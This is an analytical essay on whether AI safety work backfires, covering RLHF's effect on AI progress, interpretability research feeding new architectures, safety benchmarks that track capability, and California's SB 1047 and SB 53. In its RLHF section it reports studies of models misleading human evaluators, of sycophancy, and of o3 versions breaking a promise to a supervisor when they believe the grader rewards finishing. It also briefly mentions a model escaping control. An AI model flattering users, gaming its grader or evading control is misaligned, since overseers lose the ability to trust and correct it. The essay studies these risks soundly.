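1. The system tries things out. A person watches pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
2. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r.
3. The system practises getting high scores from the reward model, which can judge far more behaviour than a person has time to watch.

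The scores are related to the choices by

P(first clip preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)].

If the first clip scores one point more than the second, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. Making the choices took less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours.

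Christiano saw this as a first step toward more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help people judge work they can't check alone. Those methods also require a system to learn from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate these examples (supervised training). The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to get high rewards from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version.

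The result was InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

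Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They meant this as good news for safety, but someone worried about capability spillover could read it as evidence that a safety team had found a cheap way to make a product much more useful.

RLHF made the model more useful, but at first it lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests. The team had to mix in some of the original training to recover most of the loss. Christiano's defence relies on this distinction between usefulness and capability. He thinks RLHF adds little to the abilities that make AI dangerous, and so speeds up progress mainly by making AI more profitable.

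### From $10 billion to weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

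Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable, but he was using a narrower definition of AI investment. Habryka included what large technology companies spend internally, and put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably willing to accept.

If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2–5% more for a year would produce one to two and a half weeks of extra progress. The true figure should be lower, because each extra dollar tends to buy less progress than the one before. Christiano guessed that a general increase of this size would produce one to two weeks of extra progress, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. Taking ChatGPT's other effects into account, he guessed that its release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks.

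Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at human-level AI than most AI investment, so he gave it three to five times the weight. That raises Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks to between three and ten. Habryka added the rest to account for investment that attracts further investment, and for a small chance that ChatGPT made the race between companies much more intense.

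Christiano's estimate of his own contribution is much smaller. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days in all. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done the most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10.

The argument from shares gives a way to compare these estimates with the benefits, by counting lost safety work. With 300 safety researchers, the figures are:

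| Estimate | Speed-up | Safety work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | About 4 days | 3 researcher-years |
| Christiano, for the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 6–23 researcher-years |
| Habryka, for RLHF's half of ChatGPT's effect | 4–8 weeks | 23–46 researcher-years |
| Habryka, for all of ChatGPT's effect | 8–16 weeks | 46–92 researcher-years |

Even Christiano's guess fits poorly with his general view that accidental harm is usually small. If 100,000 people are advancing AI, four years of work by an average person among them brings it forward by about 20 minutes. Christiano's guess of four days is nearly 300 times as much. By this measure, his four years of work took a little over three years from other safety researchers, so the work was a large net gain only if his years were worth much more than average. They probably were. Both fields were also smaller then, so the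 multiple of 300 is too high. Still, the calculation shows that an average can be badly wrong for an unusually influential researcher.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good conversations. In his view, it took off because it was easy to use, the underlying models had improved, and the public hadn't noticed how good they already were. He had seen only a modest difference in comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with supervised learning and the other with RLHF.

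The InstructGPT results suggest that the difference was more than trivial. Contractors preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one about 73% of the time. But the supervised model learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company without RLHF would have had a strong incentive to collect more.

Habryka thought average quality mattered less than the worst answers, because offensive or controversial output had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots. He pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for its hostility to users soon after its launch in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older supervised models didn't.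 The case is weak evidence because the people discussing it were guessing how Microsoft had trained the model.

If products built with supervised training would have sold just as well, RLHF did little to speed up AI. It could still have done the good Christiano most wanted, which was to prepare the way for more ambitious alignment methods. The dispute is therefore about how much RLHF backfired, and if Christiano is right, most of its benefits remain.

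If somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, the research did less to speed up AI, but it also brought fewer benefits. Christiano thinks others would definitely have developed it sooner or later, and that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have developed it or something equally good. The 2017 paper gives his view some support. It lists ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings. Christiano and colleagues, who describe their basic approach as the same as in two papers from 2012 and 2014, mainly applied it at a larger scale.

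Habryka replied that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up RLHF before ChatGPT, and that its staff came largely from OpenAI. He also remembered people defending their RLHF work by saying it might not otherwise happen. They couldn't consistently use that argument to take credit for the benefits while dismissing the harm because others would have done the work anyway.

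Another participant argued that the work achieved nothing if others would have done it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived two years later, then its benefits and harms are limited to those of having it two years earlier. Work that others would have done anyway is therefore more likely to fail.

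Christiano found another argument for a small impact more convincing. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while the industry developed RLHF. He had expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. This criticism is about failure risk, because it implies that the work had smaller benefits but not that it sped up AI any less.

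### Does delay only store up faster progress?

Even if RLHF did speed up AI, Christiano thinks it did less harm than one would expect from the number of weeks gained, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would then have been slower for a while, but faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. The gap between what the technology can do and what people get out of it is called an overhang.

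Low spending can create an overhang too, because companies used to spending little can increase their spending very quickly once they see what AI can do. Christiano would therefore rather the first systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so a week lost in 2018, when few people were working on the problem, mattered little. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF. If they cancel three quarters of it, Habryka's estimate of four to eight weeks for RLHF falls to one or two.

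How much they cancel depends on what builds up during a delay. Without ChatGPT, new research ideas and faster general-purpose chips would mostly still have arrived and been available to whoever started later, but the data centres that companies built because of ChatGPT would not have been. Another participant objected that people might use a delay well, by deciding together not to rush afterwards.

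Habryka also thought that having Google and Microsoft in the race would make regulation much harder to achieve, a worry that applies even if there was an overhang. One reply was that ChatGPT might instead have made regulation easier, because large companies may favour rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and because sudden advances make the public more willing to support regulation.

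### Does RLHF hide problems?

The other main charge is that RLHF hides a model's faults from the people who need to find them. The reward model learns what people approve of, and they sometimes approve of bad behaviour that looks good. In an example OpenAI reported in 2017, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines that helped the human judges see depth.

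RLHF can teach language models to mislead the people who evaluate them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment where people judged whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing without making the model better at the task, and people's error rate when judging computer programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, so much of the problem came from errors in the reward.

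Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, shows how such an error grows. The computer scientists Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it to people preferring answers that agree with the user. The reward model picks up the preference, and further training then strengthens it. In the simplest case, where agreeing with a false claim earns d more points than correcting it,

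new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(βd),

where β is how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and d is 1. With β at 1 it will agree 40% of the time, and with β at 2, 65%.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave higher rewards on average to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the user. When the researchers drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions but fell on the others. Human feedback can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what it rewards. The researchers also propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, although this needs a reliable way to detect agreement.

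OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

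The case supports the charge in one respect. OpenAI relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check was likely to miss mistakes introduced in training. But the fault was obvious within days of release. Concealment would matter far more for a fault that nobody could see in ordinary use.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a fault of that kind. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to please its grader (the process that scores its answers) behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs about what the developers intended and what the grader rewarded. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and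 included no safety training.

Researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos, which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. For a second copy of each version, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

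| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers found the same pattern in a test about falsifying reports. In tests of coding style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, but their preferences between users, OpenAI's leaders and the law changed much less.

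If a model behaves well only because it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, passing a safety test is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that safety training may teach such a model more about what graders reward without changing what it is trying to do. But they haven't shown that this happens, and their main result comes from a single training run.

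Also, the grader in the invented documents scored code automatically, so the result isn't about RLHF itself. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train models against automated graders whether or not anyone uses human feedback. The experiment shows that training for reward can produce good behaviour for the wrong reasons, but not that the people who developed RLHF made this more common.

Christiano makes a similar argument against the whole charge. He thinks that without RLHF, companies would cover up the same faults with cruder fixes, and wouldn't be forced to find deeper solutions. Researchers who want to see the faults can still train models without RLHF. If he is right, RLHF does almost nothing to conceal faults that would otherwise be visible. But cruder fixes may leave more faults visible, as Habryka thought had happened with Bing, and visible faults might make a company wait.

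### What safety researchers got in return

RLHF did improve the behaviour of language models. When Ouyang and colleagues gave models a text to work from, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when they told it to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. The gains were also partly commercial, since better behaviour made the models easier to sell, and making safety easier to achieve can lead to more deployment, as in Casper's Jevons argument.

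Christiano puts more weight on what researchers learned. They found that human feedback works with a practical amount of data, which made some earlier alignment research unnecessary, and they gained experience getting theoretical ideas to work in large models. He also thinks people will take the deeper problems with RLHF more seriously once they can see them in a working system, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. The sycophancy and promise-breaking experiments are the kind of research he had in mind.

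He concedes that most of these benefits would disappear if training AI on human evaluations turns out to be a dead end for powerful systems. The work would then have backfired, because it would have sped up AI without achieving its main purpose. He doesn't think anyone has shown that the approach is a dead end, because almost all the arguments against it apply only to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond.

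Suppose the early work saved a year each for a tenth of 300 safety researchers, or 30 researcher-years, provided the approach isn't a dead end. If the chance of a dead end is 50%, the expected benefit is 15 researcher-years. That is about five times the loss implied by Christiano's figure of a few days, but less than the 23 to 46 researcher-years implied by Habryka's figures for RLHF, before any allowance for an overhang. If an overhang cancelled three quarters of Habryka's loss, it would fall to between 6 and 12 researcher-years, and the expected benefit would again be larger.

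Christiano thinks the strongest argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train large language models at all, rather than that they worked on RLHF.

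## Does published interpretability research help capabilities more than safety?

Critics worry that when interpretability researchers publish what they have learned about how models work, people trying to build stronger models can learn from it too. This differs from the concern about RLHF, which is a method that companies put straight into their products.

Most of the worry concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its tools. Some split a model's internal activity into features, patterns that stand for something recognisable, such as explosives. Others trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to a particular output. Safety researchers hope these tools will catch what ordinary tests miss. In one experiment, researchers found signs in a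 model's internal activity of deliberately hidden bad behaviour that standard tests of its answers hadn't revealed.

The same understanding could help developers build better architectures, the basic designs of neural networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives an example from 2013, when two researchers developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find a better classifier. This understanding could also speed up debugging. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) points out that developers could adjust a model much faster if a tool reliably showed whether it had learned a given concept. Training might also take less compute. Networks seem to pack many features into the same neurons, which researchers call superposition, and Hobbhahn and Chan think that understanding this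 properly might cut the compute needed for today's main architecture tenfold.

Interpretability research could also help developers by increasing customers' trust in their models. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of interpretability findings because nobody can certify that they are valid. If the findings could be certified, hospitals might buy models they now refuse. Developers would gain revenue even if the models became no more capable, and Casper's argument that safer systems lead to more deployment would apply.

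### From induction heads to H3

The best-known example of interpretability influencing architecture began in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads". Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier token and copy over whatever is relevant. An induction head uses attention to continue a pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the head finds what came next last time and predicts "Dalloway". The researchers argued that this kind of lookup accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

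Attention needs about 100 times as many comparisons for a text ten times as long. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a fixed-size summary, but they used to be worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the induction-head research to find out why. They gave small models two tests. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it saw a list of pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then had to give the number paired with one of the letters.

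Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different parts of a text. The team designed a new layer, H3, to do both.

The table gives accuracy on the two tests, followed by perplexity on ordinary text for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Gated State Spaces is an earlier design that Fu and colleagues used for comparison.

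| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 nearly closed the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and attention beat the transformer. But the last column makes the borrowed insight look less important. H3 beats the older design by 3.0 points on its own, but by only 0.2 when both have two attention layers. At this size, adding two ordinary attention layers improved the older design more than replacing it with H3 did.

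In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the tests, which they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and used them to design a replacement for attention. They also cited the induction-head research as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, so a replacement that used less computation seemed possible. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation.

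Hobbhahn and Chan confirmed with the researchers behind two capabilities papers that the induction-head work had been a core motivation. That work gave the researchers a diagnosis and a way to test for the problem, rather than a component to copy.

### Did the borrowed idea last?

According to Potts, people often expect such designs to disappear because of the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's view that simple systems with more computing power eventually beat systems that depend on human insight.

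*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) did continue this line of research, though. It built on H3's design and used the induction-head test to explain what earlier state space models lacked, which was the ability to choose what to remember based on content. Its 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size. But the model also needed a new algorithm to run efficiently on graphics chips, and that algorithm didn't come from interpretability.

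Developers have since used related designs in much larger models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layer counts for several. Qwen3.5, which has up to 397 billion parameters, uses three layers of linear attention (another substitute that takes less compute and keeps a running summary) for every layer of full attention. The 56-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H has 54 layers of Mamba's successor and only 10 of attention. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, also found that hybrids became more common across 59 releases from 14 model families.

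It is much less clear how much credit the induction-head research deserves. Tan and colleagues date linear attention to 2020 and the update rule behind Qwen3.5's version to 2021. Both predate Anthropic's work, although Qwen3.5's version also draws on Mamba's successor. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall, one of their two tests, to a different paper, so at least that test was available without Anthropic's work.

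Large models have also kept some ordinary attention, which still does the lookup that H3 was meant to take over. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models the attention layers do the lookup, while the linear layers help determine what to look up. The tests may have lasted longer than the designs, since *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) still uses associative recall and an induction-head test to judge a new architecture.

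Even a real gain may not have brought powerful AI much closer. Suppose Hyena's 20% saving had held for the largest models, and that the effective computing power behind them grows fourfold each year. The saving would equal about eight weeks of growth. If someone else would have found the same design a year later, AI would be eight weeks ahead for that year, and the lead would then disappear. The date of powerful AI would change only if it arrived within the year, or if the temporary lead attracted money or led to further discoveries. Critics of RLHF can point to the investment that followed ChatGPT, but no comparable event followed H3 or Hyena.

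### Publish, or share with a few people?

Christiano's argument from shares is less reassuring here. It compares one safety researcher's accidental contribution with the work of 100,000 people advancing AI, but all 100,000 can use a published finding. Suppose a paper makes capabilities research 1% faster for a year. AI arrives about four days sooner, and 300 safety researchers lose three researcher-years between them. If the paper also makes safety research 10% faster for that year, the field gains 30 researcher-years. In general,

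gain / loss = a / b,

where a is the percentage by which the paper speeds up safety research and b is the percentage by which it speeds up capabilities research. The number of people on each side cancels out. A paper does more good than harm, by this measure, if a is larger than b.

Hobbhahn and Chan use a similar criterion without the formula, and think the answer varies from paper to paper. They suspect that a and b tend to rise together, because a tool that gives real insight into a model is useful to everyone. In 2023 they knew of very few capability gains from interpretability, but thought this might only mean that the field was too far behind to be useful for anything.

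The case for publishing is that alignment is probably too hard for a small circle to solve. Newcomers need something to build on, academics need publications for their careers, and researchers check their work more carefully when others will read it. The case against is that nobody can take back a published insight, and most machine learning researchers who read it will care more about capabilities than alignment. A few papers will also have most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers are weak evidence of what a major one would do. Companies might also train models against a published deception detector, which could teach the models to fool it.

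Hobbhahn and Chan recommend choosing the audience for a result based on its risk. Researchers might first share a fundamental insight about how networks work with a few trusted people, while they can present another example of a known kind of circuit at a conference. For results in between, they can post on an online forum where many readers care about alignment or release a public preprint. Hobbhahn and Chan tell beginners not to worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to be dangerous.

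Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, opposed keeping interpretability research secret because the field needed to grow and wasn't yet good at interpreting models. He thought that what researchers worked on mattered more than whether they published it, and that work too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing. Casper took a similar view, and added that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable.

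A contributor named Lucius thought real progress on alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He thought this understanding would carry a high risk of large capability gains, and wanted researchers to set up ways of sharing it confidentially before they needed them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would ideally like a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other but not with outsiders.

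If Lucius is right, Nanda and Casper's rule would exclude some of the most valuable safety research, because the insights that matter most for alignment would also be the most dangerous to publish. If he is wrong, secrecy would slow a young field for little benefit. The induction-head case doesn't settle this, because it involved a much shallower understanding than he had in mind.

More recent statements favour openness. In August 2025, Potts posted a discussion paper for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire were organising. He listed H3 as a success, and urged the field to "book some more concrete wins when it comes to improving models" and to "diversify away from AI safety". In 2023, Nanda had said he would be sad if the field started rewarding people for making models better. Potts has good reasons for his advice, since useful results attract talent and counter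 the claim that interpretability is a dead end. But someone worried about spillover would count some of those wins as harm.

Barez and colleagues argued in November 2026 that dual use is no reason to restrict interpretability research. They say openness lets others check results and find failures, and they released code that reproduces some of the field's main findings. Their survey covers four risks (false confidence, tools that fail in use, attacks, and taking resources from better work) but not faster progress in capabilities.

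They are concerned with misuse by attackers. For example, a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help someone write requests that avoid the refusal. They advise researchers to withhold such details when the potential harm warrants it, and to help developers fix a weakness before describing it publicly. This is sensible for a flaw that a developer can fix, but it doesn't help with an architectural insight, because there is no flaw to fix.

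### Has it made models safer?

Potts, who calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, says he still knows of no case where it has succeeded in improving safety. His example is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem by studying the model's behaviour and changing its training and instructions, without identifying any circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually.

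One obstacle is that researchers can't easily tell when an explanation is right. Barez and colleagues describe three successive studies of how small networks learn a type of algebra. The second found the first's explanation incomplete, and the third found both incomplete. Lan and colleagues cite another case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare.

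Tools that work in the laboratory can also fail elsewhere. Researchers can steer a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity, for example to make it less toxic. But the effect often weakens on related tasks, and the developer gets no warning when it stops working. AI agents that investigate other models haven't clearly done better with one of the newer interpretability tools than by asking the models questions and studying the answers.

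Interpretability methods are also hard to scale. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of tool for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on GPUs, and they consider the largest models out of reach for now. That is not much computing time for a large AI company, so the more serious limit may be that current methods explain only part of a model's behaviour.

That limit can also make a failed safety effort backfire. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception. Suppose one model in ten has such a circuit, equally likely to be anywhere in the model. The team's result lowers the chance that this model has one from 10% to only about 7%. If a company drops other precautions because of that result, it would have been safer without the analysis. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers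 state how much of a model they examined and never rely on such an analysis alone.

Interpretability has contributed to a new architecture in at least one documented case, while its benefits for safety are still mostly prospective. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that b is larger than a. Architecture designers can quickly test an idea by training a small model and measuring its perplexity. Safety researchers have no such test for whether they have found every dangerous circuit, so their successes would appear more slowly even if the research helped both groups equally.

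### Can anyone measure the spillover?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, to give each model a single capability score. These scores captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

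A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | Safety property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
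| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not deferring to users' mistakes | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, but the result could depend heavily on the choice of measure. Of two common ways to score how well a model judges its own uncertainty, one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other had a 20.1% correlation. The first correlation is higher because that score also rewards a model for getting more answers right.

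High correlations make safety-washing easier, but they don't show that safety research caused any gain in capabilities. Larger models trained with more computing power may do better on both kinds of test even if safety research contributed nothing to them. With only 26 models, the figures are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, but with a measured correlation of 40%, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 70%.

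A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. RLHF, for example, made GPT-3 more useful while at first lowering some of its test scores. The induction-head research didn't change any model's score until other people used it to design new models. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency, the area that includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

To measure the spillover from a training method, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the method and compare capability and safety. For a published idea, they would need to trace who used it and ask what those people would have done without it, as Hobbhahn and Chan began to do.

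The correlations are more useful for spotting failure risk. If a safety score rises as models become more capable, a project to raise it may only produce gains that would have come with the next model anyway. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. Sycophancy was one such problem in their 2024 data, and a year later OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of it.

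## Does early AI regulation help or set back later regulation?

Early regulation is a good place to look for backfire because lawmaking leaves a public record of drafts, votes and stated reasons, whereas it is hard to trace who has used a published research idea. However, the record can't show what lawmakers would have done without the early regulation.

An early AI law fails if developers carry on as they would have anyway. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, runs some risk of this. It requires the biggest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But it doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, according to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company that already published such a document may have had little to change. SB 53 would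 backfire only if AI ended up more dangerous than it would have been without the law.

### How a rule could make things worse

Early regulation could lock in the wrong standard. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

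Size thresholds also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing power. Suppose the power needed falls by two thirds each year. If training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, which was the threshold in both California bills, it will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the rule will no longer cover it. The rule will then have failed, and it will have backfired if it also keeps lawmakers from writing a better one.

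Newsom also thought SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security". False assurance does harm if it leads people to drop other precautions, as a company might after an incomplete interpretability analysis. Other worries are that an expensive or clumsy law will unite its opponents against later ones, that developers will move to countries with laxer rules, and that only the largest companies will be able to afford to comply.

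An early law can also take the place of a stronger one. It may do so formally, as when a national law overrides state laws (which lawyers call pre-emption), or by satisfying the demand for action. The total effect is

b + (p₁ − p₀)B,

where b is the early law's direct benefit, B is the extra benefit of a stronger law, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of getting the stronger law without and with the early one. Suppose the early law lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and a stronger law would lower it by a further 4. The early law then does harm if it makes the stronger law more than five percentage points less likely. If it makes the stronger law five points more likely, its benefit doubles. A modest law's effect on politics can therefore matter more than its provisions.

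### The Collingridge dilemma

The main argument for acting early comes from the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Californian officials took seriously the danger of waiting to regulate AI. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a warning from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that delay could "make mitigation impossible" if AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Newsom agreed even in his veto message that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

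But the dilemma supports only some kinds of early rules, because laws also become harder to change once companies and officials have organised their work around them. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Early rules fit that advice best if they are easy to revise and give governments information they would otherwise lack.

By this test, SB 1047 was better than Newsom's criticism of its threshold suggests, because it would have let a state board update which models it covered. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power. Instead, a state department must recommend changes every year from 2027, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

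### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have put duties on developers before they began training a model. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm.

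| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 | Signed on 29 September 2025 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that take 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | A written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully | A published risk framework and a report on each new model |
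| Oversight | A new state board, which would set auditing standards | Incident reports to the state's emergency office |

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, based SB 53 on their recommendations. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Office of the Governor of California announced the signing exactly a year after the veto, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

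Before passing SB 53, lawmakers also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A model that escapes its developer's control counts under that heading only if somebody is hurt or killed. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under a separate heading, for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Leaving out near misses weakens the law where it matters most under Collingridge's argument, because officials could use near misses to learn about a danger early.

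Whether SB 1047 backfired depends on what California would have done if Wiener had never introduced it. SB 53 is much weaker than what he wanted, but there is no sign that a stronger law was on its way. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers, and the path from his veto to the experts to SB 53 is well documented. California might have passed a disclosure law anyway, perhaps after New York did, in which case SB 1047 achieved little. It is harder to think of a plausible way that the bill left California with weaker rules.

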